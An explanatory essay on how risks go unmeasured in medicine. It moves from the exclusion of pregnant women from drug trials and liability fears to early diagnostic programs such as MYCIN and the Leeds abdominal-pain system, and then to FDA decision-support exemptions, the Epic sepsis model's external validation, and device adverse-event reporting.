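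In 1962 Congress required companies to provide evidence that a new drug was safe and effective before selling it. In 1977 the FDA advised against including women who could become pregnant in early trials. In 1993 Congress required research funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to include women, but pregnant women were still commonly excluded. In 2022, 69% of NIH-funded late-stage trials that were still recruiting excluded them. The true share is probably higher, because many trials don't report all their entry rules.

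Thalidomide harmed people through ordinary use and free samples. Modern animal tests and small trials would probably have revealed the danger, so the disaster is a better argument for studying drugs in pregnancy than for avoiding it.

### What sponsors fear

A trial's sponsor, the company or institution behind it, has reason to worry about injuring a child because damages may have to cover a lifetime of care and the child never agreed to take the risk. In most US states, the time limit for suing doesn't start until the child turns 18. Some claims arise even later. Doctors gave pregnant women the synthetic hormone DES until 1971 to prevent miscarriage, although a trial in the 1950s had found that it didn't work. Those women's daughters still have a raised risk of several cancers in their 40s and 50s.

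A sponsor can also face lawsuits over injuries that its drug did not cause. About 3% of babies have a serious birth anomaly whatever their mothers take, so a trial with 1,000 pregnant women would probably include about 30 such births. Doctors prescribed the morning sickness drug Bendectin to more than 30 million people between 1956 and 1983. At the usual rate, some 900,000 of them would have had a baby with a serious anomaly even if the drug were harmless. Scientists never established that Bendectin caused any anomalies, but its maker withdrew it because of the cost of the lawsuits.

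A company can even be in a stronger legal position if it doesn't know a drug's risks in pregnancy. If a marketed drug injures a fetus, the maker can argue that it was unaware of the risk and had no duty to look for it, since the FDA doesn't require trials in pregnancy. It would lose that argument if it had run such a trial and seen a worrying result. The defence is not certain to work, however. People who sued over the antidepressant Paxil and the anti-nausea drug Zofran argued that the makers should have studied the risks in pregnancy.

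### Searching for the lawsuits

Congress wanted to know how much of the liability was real rather than perceived. Nobody had surveyed the lawsuits before, so the committee commissioned the law firm Hogan Lovells to search for American cases over medical products that pregnant or breastfeeding women had used in trials or after approval.

The lawyers found no reported case alleging injury from a pregnant woman's participation in a trial under the rules that followed the 1962 law. They found more than 1,000 cases over products already on sale. These cases involved 36 products, not counting DES. For breastfeeding women, they again found no trial cases, and the only marketed drug with reported cases was bromocriptine, which suppresses milk production. Those cases concerned injuries to mothers, not babies.

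The record of zero lawsuits is inconclusive, partly because nobody knows how many pregnant women have taken part in trials. The National Academies acknowledge this, and also that settlements are usually private and state trial courts seldom publish their opinions. For a rough comparison, suppose 100 million American women have taken a prescription drug while pregnant since 1962. A thousand lawsuits would then be one for every 100,000 women. By the rule of three, it would take 300,000 pregnant trial participants without a lawsuit to show that the rate in trials is no higher than that. A late-stage drug trial typically has 300 to 3,000 participants, and most such trials exclude pregnant women.

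So the survey is good evidence that trials have cost sponsors little in court, but weak evidence about what would happen if sponsors enrolled many more pregnant women. It also can't rule out that sponsors excluded pregnant women for fear of lawsuits, because excluding them would have left few participants who could sue.

Comparing legal systems is more informative, and it comes close to the comparison that nobody has yet run for AI tools. In the European Union, sponsors must carry insurance that compensates people for research injuries. European courts also award punitive damages less often than American ones, and rely less on juries, which tend to set higher awards than judges do. Yet European researchers routinely exclude pregnant women too. The committee takes this as evidence that liability is not a primary reason for exclusion in the United States, though it formally concludes only that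 liability is not the "sole factor" and that people perceive more of it than exists.

The other factors include cost, the risk to a company's reputation, a shortage of expertise and difficulty recruiting participants. But the FDA's rules may matter more than any of these. A company can win approval to sell a drug to adults without studying it in pregnancy, so it has little to gain by paying for such a study.

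### The Covid-19 vaccines

In March 2020 the US government used a 2005 law for public health emergencies to give developers of Covid-19 vaccines immunity from injury lawsuits. A federal programme would instead compensate people with serious injuries, and it could cover products still in development. The trials that led to authorisation still excluded pregnant women.

This is evidence against liability as the main cause, but it isn't conclusive. The companies were trying to finish their trials within months, and it can take nine months to learn the outcome of a pregnancy. Legal immunity also doesn't protect a company's reputation.

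When Covid-19 vaccines were authorised for adults, pregnant women had to decide whether to take them without trial results from other pregnant women. The National Academies describe the confusion and hesitancy that followed. Pregnant women are more likely than others to become severely ill or die from Covid-19, so declining the vaccine carried its own risk, even though it may have felt cautious. ClinicalTrials.gov, the US registry, lists only two trials of the vaccines in pregnancy, one for the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine and one for Johnson & Johnson's. Both started after the first authorisations, and in January 2024 neither entry listed any resulting publication.

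The evidence that the vaccines were safe and effective in pregnancy came instead from studies of women who received them in ordinary use, and it came long after the vaccines became available. The manufacturers had legal immunity throughout, while the women who accepted vaccination early took an unknown risk and supplied the data that later patients relied on. Those who declined were unprotected, and the committee thinks the delay probably led to worse health for some women and their babies.

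With thalidomide, the missing data let people believe that a dangerous drug was safe. With the vaccines, it let them fear a safe one.

### Compensation and guidance

In the 1980s, lawsuits were threatening to cause vaccine shortages, so Congress created a programme, funded by a small tax on vaccines, that compensates people injured by vaccines without making them prove fault. Since 2016 it has also accepted claims for children allegedly injured by a vaccine their mother received while pregnant. Lawsuits over the covered vaccines are now fairly rare, although claimants face long waits. But the programme covers only vaccines already on the market, so it doesn't protect companies running trials.

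To fill that gap, the National Academies recommend that federal research grants pay for trial insurance with no-fault compensation. The European experience suggests that insurance alone won't bring pregnant women into trials, and most of the committee's nine recommendations deal with other obstacles. The committee wants the FDA to expect studies in pregnancy to begin by the end of Phase III, usually the last stage before approval, and to make companies include pregnant women in their plans for recruiting diverse participants. It also wants Congress to let the FDA require such studies, and to reward companies that run them on drugs already on sale, for example by giving those companies more time without competition. Congress has already done both for research in children.

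The remaining recommendations are clearer rules for ethics boards, more NIH research, a central store of safety data, and certificates that keep participants' health information confidential. Those certificates have mattered more since 2022, when the Supreme Court's *Dobbs* decision removed the constitutional right to abortion. The committee expects that decision to increase liability for trials in pregnancy, which is another reason not to predict future lawsuits from the absence of past ones.

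Regulators have since moved slowly towards inclusion. In May 2025, an international council of regulators and drug companies endorsed the draft guideline in FDA's *E21 Inclusion of Pregnant and Breastfeeding Women in Clinical Trials*, which covers any product that women of childbearing potential are likely to use. Under it, sponsors should consider including pregnant women, and should plan early either how to collect data on pregnancy or how to justify not doing so. The guideline is not binding on companies, and the final version is not due until early 2028, according to the notice *EMA Publishes Comments on ICH E21*.

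In October 2026 the World Health Organization introduced an online resource on including pregnant women in trials (WHO, *Launch of the knowledge portal*, 2026). Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA (2026), reported in November that pregnant women are still included in fewer than 1% of UK clinical trials.

Even if trials fully included pregnant women, some harms would be discovered only later. A trial would need about 5,300 pregnant women in each of its two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in serious birth anomalies from 3% to 4%. It would need far fewer to detect a defect as unusual as thalidomide's, but no trial of ordinary length would have caught the cancers caused by DES. *Towards improving the safety of medication use in pregnancy* (Jardine and de Bruijn, 2026) suggests that observational studies, which follow women who are taking a drug anyway, may be the quickest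 and most effective way to fill the gap.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Excluding pregnant women from drug trials moves risk out of the trial and into use that nobody monitors, and this is the part of the precedent that best carries over to AI. Suppose a drug causes a distinctive defect in 1% of pregnancies. A trial with 300 pregnant women would have three cases on average and a 95% chance of at least one. If the sponsor excludes pregnant women and 100,000 of them take the drug each year, the drug will injure 1,000 babies a year until somebody spots the pattern. The National Academies describe such patients as "participants in large, uncontrolled experiments that typically will not produce useful data". The same could be true of people who ask a chatbot about a drug dose while their hospital keeps AI out of dosing decisions.

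The gap also sustains itself, like the insurance loop. Without data on a drug in pregnancy, sponsors worry more about unknown harm to the fetus, so they avoid the trials that would supply the data.

The comparison is weaker on regulation. A drug company must run trials before it can sell a drug, and each trial has written rules about who may take part. Researchers can therefore count the trials that exclude pregnant women and the drugs that lack data on them, and a legislature can require the missing studies for approval. Most AI needs no trial before release, so nobody lists the uses that testing left out, and regulators have no approval to withhold until those uses are tested.

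Drug use during pregnancy is also much easier to trace than a chatbot's advice, which is often missing from medical records. Those records usually show that a woman was pregnant and which drugs her doctor prescribed, and if researchers can link her record to her child's, they can learn what happened to the baby.

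## MYCIN and the first diagnostic programs

A team at Stanford University began work in 1972 on MYCIN, a program to advise doctors on antibiotics for severe infections. In a blinded test published in 1979, specialists rated its prescriptions above those of Stanford's infectious disease faculty, but no hospital ever used it in routine care. The developers published their reasons for stopping, so readers can check whether fear of lawsuits was to blame.

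### How MYCIN reached a recommendation

Meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain, can kill a patient before the laboratory has identified the organism, so the doctor has to choose drugs on incomplete evidence. MYCIN handled this with about 600 rules, each linking some conditions to a conclusion. Under one rule, if a blood culture contained a rod-shaped organism that did not hold a standard laboratory stain, and the patient had serious burns, there was weak evidence that the organism was *Pseudomonas*. The rule gave this conclusion a certainty factor of 0.4, on a scale from −1 (false) through 0 (unknown) to 1 (true).

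The program worked backwards from its goal. To recommend a treatment, it first had to establish whether the patient had an organism that needed treating, so it searched for rules with conclusions about that. The conditions of those rules became new goals, and the search continued until it reached facts that only the doctor could supply, at which point the program asked for them. When two rules supported the same conclusion with certainty factors x and y, MYCIN combined them:

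combined certainty = x + y − xy

Certainty factors of 0.8 and 0.5 for the same conclusion combined to give 0.9, while 0.8 for and 0.8 against cancelled out. MYCIN then chose drugs to cover the organisms it had listed as likely, checked for problems such as allergies, and calculated the dose. The doctor could ask why the program needed a fact or how it had reached a conclusion.

MYCIN's certainty factors came from specialists' judgement, not from counts of patients, so finding out how often its advice would be right required a test.

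### Ten cases of meningitis

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) describes a test of MYCIN. A doctor who didn't know how the program worked picked ten difficult past cases from a county hospital. MYCIN, five faculty specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight meningitis specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one prescriber was a program.

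| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable", out of 80 | Cases acceptable to most evaluators, out of 10 | Cases where treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists | 34 to 50 (42.5% to 62.5%) | 3 to 5 | 0 or 1 |
| Fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

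This is good evidence that MYCIN could prescribe about as well as specialists from a written summary of a hard case, but weak evidence that it was better than they were. The best-rated faculty member was only two ratings behind, and the 80 ratings are not independent, because each prescription received eight of them. In the three cases where MYCIN did not get a majority, it had prescribed penicillin alone and many evaluators wanted two drugs.

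The last column depends heavily on one patient, who had tuberculous meningitis. All five prescribers who missed an organism missed that one, and the student also missed two others. With a different tuberculosis patient, the whole faculty might have missed none, as MYCIN did. By the exact version of the rule of three, missing none in ten cases is compatible with a miss rate as high as 26%.

The 65% figure also doesn't estimate how MYCIN would have done with ordinary admissions, because the researchers chose varied and difficult cases rather than a representative sample. They expected specialists to agree more often about routine cases. MYCIN received complete summaries that someone had prepared from the patients' charts, whereas a tired doctor at a bedside might have left out a symptom or typed it in wrongly.

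Yu and colleagues wrote that the data "demonstrate the program's reliability", but ten cases are too few to support that claim. They mentioned several hundred other test cases but gave no error rates for them. They also called for studies in clinics and listed as open questions the program's acceptability to doctors, its effect on patients, its cost and its "legal implications".

*PUFF* (Aikins, Kunz and colleagues, 1983) does report a weakness in MYCIN, whose results often suffered because it lacked knowledge of other diseases the patient had. Shortliffe, who had written the original MYCIN program as a doctoral project, co-wrote the paper.

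### Why MYCIN stayed out of the clinic

In 1984 Shortliffe and the computer scientist Bruce Buchanan published a book about the project. One chapter, *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, explains why the team never took MYCIN into the clinic. Two of its infectious disease experts were leaving Stanford, money to extend the program's knowledge was hard to find, and the researchers had become more interested in building something new. The chapter says that they could have overcome these obstacles but knew that, for "mundane reasons", doctors were unlikely to accept the program.

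Most doctors saw no need for help choosing antibiotics. To consult MYCIN, they would have had to find a free terminal, log on and type answers to a long series of questions, many about laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held. MYCIN ran on a shared research machine, and when that was busy a consultation could take 30 minutes to an hour. Giving the program its own machine was unrealistic at the time. The team stopped developing it in late 1978, and within five years new antibiotics had made much of its knowledge obsolete.

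Liability is not on the list, but the developers gave up before any hospital had to decide whether to accept the legal risk, and a hospital's lawyers might have refused.

The team's next program, ONCOCIN, is better evidence. It advised on chemotherapy for patients in experimental treatment plans, where a wrong dose can kill. Doctors in Stanford's cancer clinic began using it on a limited scale in May 1981. A session took five to seven minutes and replaced a form doctors filled in by hand, and they could change any recommendation. If fear of lawsuits had been enough to keep MYCIN out of Stanford's wards, it should have kept ONCOCIN out of the cancer clinic too. The comparison isn't perfect, since ONCOCIN's patients were already taking part in research and written protocols governed most of their treatment.

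Doctors were only moderately worried about the law. *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (Teach and Shortliffe, 1981) surveyed 146 physicians about 17 possible effects of computer consultation, on a scale from −2 (likely) to +2 (unlikely). "Serious legal and ethical problems (e.g., malpractice)" scored +0.32, so on average doctors thought them slightly unlikely. But opinions varied widely, and doctors rated only four of the 17 effects as more likely. A separate group of 29 researchers and computing specialists scored the same item at −0.04. The physicians surveyed were probably more favourable to computers than most, because 85 of them had signed up for a course on AI in medicine, and only 41% of the others approached replied.

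The physicians' main demand was that a program explain its advice, and they did not insist that it never make a wrong diagnosis. They thought wasting their time was the least likely effect of computers (+1.05), so they can't have been picturing a program that took half an hour per patient.

Other accounts from the time do mention liability. In *Anticipating the Second Decade*, Shortliffe and Clancey list it among the major practical barriers, along with connecting programs to patient databases and training people to use them. They also set out seven steps for showing that a medical program works, from proving that doctors need it, through expert-level accuracy, to benefits for patients and value for money. They say most programs had been evaluated only for accuracy, the second step. The test of MYCIN on ten cases also belongs to that step.

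Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits (1987), in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, blame the rule-based method. Internal medicine was too broad to capture in rules, and new rules could interfere with old ones in ways that were hard to predict or fix. The rules also recorded what experts did but not why, and the programs had no overall strategy for diagnosis. Nearly all the successes of rule-based programs had been outside medicine, in jobs such as finding faults in telephone lines, partly because people could tolerate a missed fault more easily than a misdiagnosis. The harm an error could do therefore influenced where these programs were deployed, though the article doesn't mention lawsuits.

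The developers mostly assumed that the doctor would answer for a program's mistakes. Schwartz and colleagues wrote that a program must justify its conclusions to "the physician responsible for the patient's care". Legal writing of the 1980s also considered the developer's liability. One argument was that developers would care less about the size of any single award than about whether courts awarded damages at all in similar cases. The more exposed they felt, the more they would spend on debugging, safety analysis and quality control. If so, the threat of liability could have led to better evidence about a program before anyone used it.

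*Beginnings of Artificial Intelligence in Medicine (AIM)* (Kulikowski, 2019) cites doctors' lack of time and the effort of keeping the programs' knowledge current. Liability was at most a secondary reason for MYCIN's absence from clinics, because the hour at the terminal would have been enough to keep most doctors from using it.

### The programs that laboratories adopted

Two similar programs did enter routine use, and both took their data mainly from laboratory equipment. PUFF interpreted lung-function tests at Pacific Medical Center in San Francisco. Its developers built it with EMYCIN, MYCIN's reasoning software without the medical rules, and then rewrote it for the hospital's computer.

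Aikins and colleagues chose the task largely because it was convenient. The measurements were already in a computer, they came from a single laboratory, and interpreting them required little knowledge of other diseases. Staff would still check each report. From 1979 PUFF handled about ten patients a day, and by the time of the 1983 account it had interpreted more than 4,000 cases. A lung specialist read every report before signing it and accepted about 85% without changes. Most changes added a comparison with the patient's earlier visits, which PUFF could not make.

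In a test on 144 new cases, PUFF's diagnosis was within one grade of severity of its own expert's in 96% of cases and of an outside specialist's in 89%. The two specialists agreed with each other in 92%. These figures measure agreement rather than accuracy. The 85% figure also counts a report as a success if the specialist overlooked an error in it.

The other program interpreted electrophoresis, a test that separates the proteins in blood and produces a curve whose peaks and areas can indicate disease. *Developing Microprocessor-Based Expert Models for Instrument Interpretation* (Weiss, Kulikowski and Galen, 1981) describes the program's 82 rules, which could reach 38 conclusions. A manufacturer built them into the instrument that reads the samples. The instrument was the first medical device on the market to have used AI techniques in its development, and it was sold despite the prospect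 of product liability claims.

The program's experts found its conclusions acceptable in all 256 test cases. The researchers had picked those cases to cover the conclusions the program could reach, not to represent what laboratories see. With a representative sample, the rule of three would put the rate of unacceptable conclusions below about 1.2%. The researchers had also deliberately left rare findings out of the program because they thought these would detract from a product for wide use. Users could write in their own opinion on unusual samples. The perfect score therefore gives no information about how well the program handles rare disorders.

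Neither record helps much in judging a program that advises on meningitis. PUFF described a set of measurements, and a specialist could correct the description before anyone acted on it. MYCIN would have used symptoms and history as well as laboratory results to recommend a drug for a patient who needed it at once. The two programs shared a reasoning method, so PUFF's 4,000 cases show that the method could run dependably in a hospital. But the medical rules were entirely different, so there have still been no trials of advice on meningitis.

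### Abdominal pain in Leeds

In Leeds, the surgeon F. T. de Dombal and his colleagues tried a simpler program on real emergency patients with severe abdominal pain. Such pain may be harmless, or it may be appendicitis, and the appendix can burst if surgeons wait too long. But operating on everyone would put many people through unnecessary surgery.

The program used Bayes's theorem, a rule for updating probabilities, and records of earlier patients. It scored each possible diagnosis by multiplying together how common the disease was and how often patients with that disease had each of the new patient's findings:

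score for a disease = P(disease) × P(first finding | disease) × P(second finding | disease) × …

Here P(finding | disease) is the share of patients with the disease who have that finding. Dividing each disease's score by the total for all diseases turns the scores into probabilities. The developers compared the program to a stethoscope, a tool whose evidence the doctor was free to disregard.

During 1971 the team ran the program on 304 patients admitted to one surgical unit, without showing the surgeons the results at the time. Its top diagnosis was right for 279 of them, or 91.8%, compared with 79.6% for the most senior doctor to see each patient. Following the program exactly would have led to six unnecessary operations on patients with harmless pain and no delays in surgery for appendicitis. The surgeons actually performed more than 20 such unnecessary operations, and six patients with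 appendicitis waited over eight hours for surgery.

The Leeds team took nearly every patient who arrived with this kind of pain. The team counted 25 failures by the program, eight of them in patients who needed urgent surgery for conditions outside its seven categories, such as a bleeding ovarian cyst. The electrophoresis test had no such cases, because its developers chose samples to match the program's conclusions.

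The trial also apparently changed how the surgeons worked while researchers were measuring them, an effect that no set of written cases could have revealed. In a longer series of 552 patients, the share of inflamed appendixes that burst before surgery fell from 36% to 4%, then moved back towards its old level after the trial closed in August 1972.

### Eight hospitals

Adams, Chan and colleagues (1986), in *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain*, report a much larger trial in eight British hospitals, two of them in Leeds. More than 250 doctors took part. The researchers compared 4,075 patients from before the program arrived with 12,662 from afterwards:

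| | Before | With the program |
|---|---|---|
| First doctor's diagnosis correct | 45.6% | 65.3% |
| Diagnosis correct after investigation | 57.9% | 74.2% |
| Appendix burst before surgery, among appendicitis patients | 23.7% | 11.5% |
| Serious management errors | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Deaths | 1.20% | 0.92% |

The program itself did much worse than in the first Leeds trial. It was right in 68.2% of the cases where doctors had used it and the final diagnosis was known (3,911 of 5,739). Including the cases that doctors had found too obvious to run through it raised the figure only slightly, to just over 70%.

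Missing cases can't explain the drop. If the program had been right about every one of the other 6,923 patients in the test period, its accuracy would still have been only 86%. A more likely cause is the quality of the findings that doctors entered. In 1971 the program used findings from a registrar, a fairly experienced surgeon in training, whereas most of the doctors in the larger trial were more junior. The larger trial also compared patients with a different database, of 6,000 people from 13 countries. About 40% of the trial's patients were in Leeds, so the 68.2% isn't a separate measure of performance elsewhere, but it shows that the original 91.8% was a poor guide to accuracy in routine use.

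The doctors nevertheless improved a great deal, and the program was only part of the reason. In four of the hospitals, Adams and colleagues gave groups of doctors different kinds of help. A structured form for recording symptoms, with no computer, raised the accuracy of first diagnoses from 45.7% to 56.7%. Adding the computer raised it to 64.8%, so the form accounted for more than half of the combined gain. When doctors also received feedback on their own performance, every hospital averaged at least 68%. Someone who saw only the overall improvement might easily have credited all of it to the software.

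The paper reports no complaints about liability. The main complaint was time, with 30% of the doctors who answered a survey saying the system took too long when they were busy. British doctors may have had less reason than American ones to fear a lawsuit, but the program still advised on emergencies in which a mistake could kill.

Even 16,737 patients were too few to show whether the program saved lives. The overall death rate fell, but chance could easily have produced the drop (p = 0.34). Deaths associated with a serious management error fell from 0.17% to 0.04% of patients, a statistically significant drop (p = 0.04), but that comparison is based on about seven deaths before the program arrived and five afterwards.

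## Clinical AI today: what is cleared, what is exempt and what is reported

The Leeds researchers published their program's failures along with its successes. Much of the software that advises American doctors today has no comparable record, and often the law doesn't require one. The FDA regulates medical devices, including a good deal of software. A company usually needs the agency's permission before selling a device, and must afterwards report deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions. Neither requirement applies to software outside the legal definition of a device, even if it advises on treatments that can be fatal.

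### The exemption for decision support

Congress created the exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. It covers clinical decision support, meaning software that helps a clinician decide what to do about a patient. The law firms' summaries in Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) describe a test with four criteria, and software must meet all of them:

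1. It does not process or analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests and monitors.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's record or published guidelines.
3. It gives its recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

The test depends much more on whether a clinician could check the advice than on how much harm bad advice could do. Suppose the supplier of the imaginary hospital's language model sells it as a dosing adviser. If the model shows a doctor the patient's weight, the kidney results and the guideline behind each dose, it may well be exempt. If it sends the dose straight to the patient, or calculates the dose from a scan, it is probably a device.

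Suppliers therefore have a reason to keep a clinician between the software and the patient, show their sources and avoid analyzing images. They also have to be careful in their advertising, because claims about time-critical use can bring software back under FDA oversight, as JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* points out. MYCIN might have passed most of this test, since it worked from typed-in facts and could show a doctor its rules. But meningitis is an emergency, which leaves a doctor little time to review them.

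The FDA issued its current interpretation, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), in January, replacing its 2022 version. Critics, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, had complained that the older version added conditions that weren't in the statute. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the agency skipped public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size, and that its commissioner wanted to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". The agency still expects developers who want to stay exempt to provide clear documentation, according to Faegre Drinker's *Key Updates in FDA's 2026 General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

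The fourth criterion is the weak point. It requires that clinicians be able to review the advice, but nobody has to check that they do, and automation bias is a reason to expect that many won't.

Exempt software doesn't have to meet the FDA's requirements before or after it goes on sale, as Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. So if a doctor follows an exempt program's bad advice and the patient dies, device law doesn't require the supplier to tell the FDA. The supplier also doesn't have to tell the agency how many hospitals use the program, so outsiders lack data on both how often it fails and how widely it is used.

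### Where hospitals use AI

About 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, according to a survey the US health department published the following year in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI*. Of those hospitals, 92% used it to predict risks to inpatients, 67% to help with scheduling and 61% to automate billing. Its use for billing had grown fastest, from 36% a year earlier.

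Doctors describe a different mix of uses. In the American Medical Association's survey, more than twice as many used AI to summarise research as to assist diagnosis. State of Utah slides for the medical board also list note-taking, paperwork and looking up evidence as the benefits AI can deliver now. Both pictures can be accurate, because a doctor knows about the tool that drafts a note but may not think of a risk model running in the background on every patient as AI or as something they "use".

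Nearly every hospital with predictive AI uses those background models to predict which inpatients will deteriorate. This is a high-stakes task, so its prevalence counts against the idea that AI stays in low-stakes work.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, which sells the electronic record software many American hospitals use, released a model in 2018 that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis from their record. Hundreds of hospitals switched it on, although the FDA had not cleared it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research in which each hour of delay in treating sepsis was associated with a 4% rise in mortality.

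Fear of liability didn't keep this model away from dangerous work, yet its failures took about three years to come to light. If deployment selection were the whole problem, they should have emerged quickly.

Epic had reported an AUROC of between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis model. The AUROC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at their own hospital, and found an AUROC of 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, and the model missed 1,709 of those (67%) while raising alerts in 6,971 stays.

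The model raised an alert in 18% of all stays. It caught 33% of sepsis cases, while alerts raised at random in the same share of stays would have caught 18%. Roughly one in eight alerted stays involved sepsis. Doctors would most want alerts for patients with sepsis who aren't getting antibiotics in time, and 183 alerted stays, about one in 38, fit that description.

Much of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's comes from how each defined a case of sepsis. Epic dated onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. It could therefore be credited with predicting sepsis that a doctor already suspected, and a case that every doctor missed might not be counted. The Michigan team used a definition closer to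 the government's and excluded scores recorded after a clinician had intervened.

None of this needed new data, because any hospital running the model already had the model's scores and the patients' diagnoses. But comparing them takes research staff, and no rule required it. A miss also doesn't look like a software failure in the hospital's records. The doctor diagnoses the sepsis late, treats it and writes it up, and the chart doesn't mention that no alert appeared. In terms of the four filters, the model had plenty of exposure in the high-stakes domain, but its failures are missing from the evidence because nobody counted them.

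Epic defended the model in Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, saying that in its own analysis the model had found more septic patients than a common scoring method while alerting for 27% fewer people. This kind of comparison is fair because a hospital that drops the model still has to screen for sepsis somehow. Epic has also pointed out that each hospital chooses the score at which alerts appear, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds*. A different threshold would have changed the 67% and the 18% but not the AUROC, which covers every threshold.

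Later tests elsewhere mostly agreed with Michigan's. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, pooled the outside tests of five Epic models:

| What the model predicts | AUROC reported by Epic | AUROC in outside tests, pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Need for end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
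| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Sepsis (version 1) | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

The lowest-stakes model, which predicts missed appointments, did worst. These are separate models predicting different things, so the table can't show how one system's accuracy changes with the stakes. But a hospital that judged all of Epic's models by the appointment model would have underestimated the deterioration model, while judging them by the deterioration model would have led it to trust the sepsis alerts too much.

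The pooled 0.65 for sepsis comes from only three studies, and results ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across hospitals. The two lowest results came from the two hospitals with the most sepsis, where 12% of patients had it. Data only from hospitals that see little sepsis would have overstated the model's performance.

### What changed in version 2

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses a more flexible type of model, trains on each hospital's own past patients, and adopts a standard clinical definition of sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version, which ran in the background on the same patients. The new version performed better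 at every site and every threshold.

This is an improvement, and the evidence for it is much better than what Epic offered in 2018. False alarms are still common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The score needed to catch 60% was 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more cases than expected or raise many more false alarms.

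The 60% figure also excludes some patients. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour when a patient had no blood count yet, so they excluded anyone who already met the criteria for sepsis by then. This removed between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. If those cases count as misses, the model caught about 42% of all sepsis at the site with the most exclusions and 54% at the site with the fewest. These lower figures judge the model harshly, since doctors may recognise many of these patients on sight, but they are closer to what people would mean by "the share of sepsis the model catches".

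Testing a sepsis alarm while it is in use can also overstate its accuracy. The definition of sepsis requires a doctor to have ordered a culture and antibiotics, so an alert that prompts those orders can help turn a borderline patient into a case, which then counts as a correct prediction. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates stayed in line with past years after the new version arrived, so the effect was probably small.

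By August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2. More than 100 organisations were still using version 1, four years after the Michigan results.

### Adverse-event reports and recalls

Failures of software that counts as a device should be better documented than those of exempt software. Makers must report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions to the FDA, which publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE.

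Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, searched MAUDE, the FDA's database of adverse event reports, for AI devices that the agency had cleared between 2010 and 2023. They linked 943 reports to a set of 823 devices. Most of the reports concerned two products, a laboratory system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor. That leaves at most 471 reports for the other 821 devices, so at least 350 of them had none.

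A device with no reports may be very safe, or hardly anyone may use it, or its users may not recognise its mistakes. MAUDE data can't distinguish between these explanations because they don't include how often devices are used, so 943 reports could have come from a million uses or a billion. A missed diagnosis also doesn't look like a malfunction. If a program known to miss one bleed in ten misses a bleed, it has performed as described, and a radiologist who overlooked it too has little reason to report the software.

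The reports that people do file often lack the information needed to tell whether AI contributed to the problem. Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, read 429 reports about AI devices. AI might have contributed to the problem in 108 of them, and another 148, about a third, had too little information to tell. The share of reports in which AI possibly played a part could therefore be anywhere from 25% to 60%. This range comes from applying Manski's worst-case bounds to the missing information.

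Recalls depend less on someone choosing to report a problem, although a company still has to find the fault. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 950 AI devices and found 182 recalls affecting 60 of them (about 6%). Diagnostic or measurement errors were the most common cause. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of the device's authorisation, which suggests that testing before sale missed faults that soon appeared in ordinary use. A recall may mean a software update rather than a withdrawal.

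These recall figures do not show that the other 94% are safe, and they are even weaker evidence about exempt software, which they exclude.

### Eye screening without a doctor

Most clinical AI produces output for a professional to use, but in 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR (now sold by its maker, Digital Diagnostics, as LumineticsCore), which screens for retinal damage caused by diabetes without a doctor having to read the images. Staff in an ordinary clinic photograph the retina, and the software indicates whether the patient should see an eye specialist or be tested again in a year.

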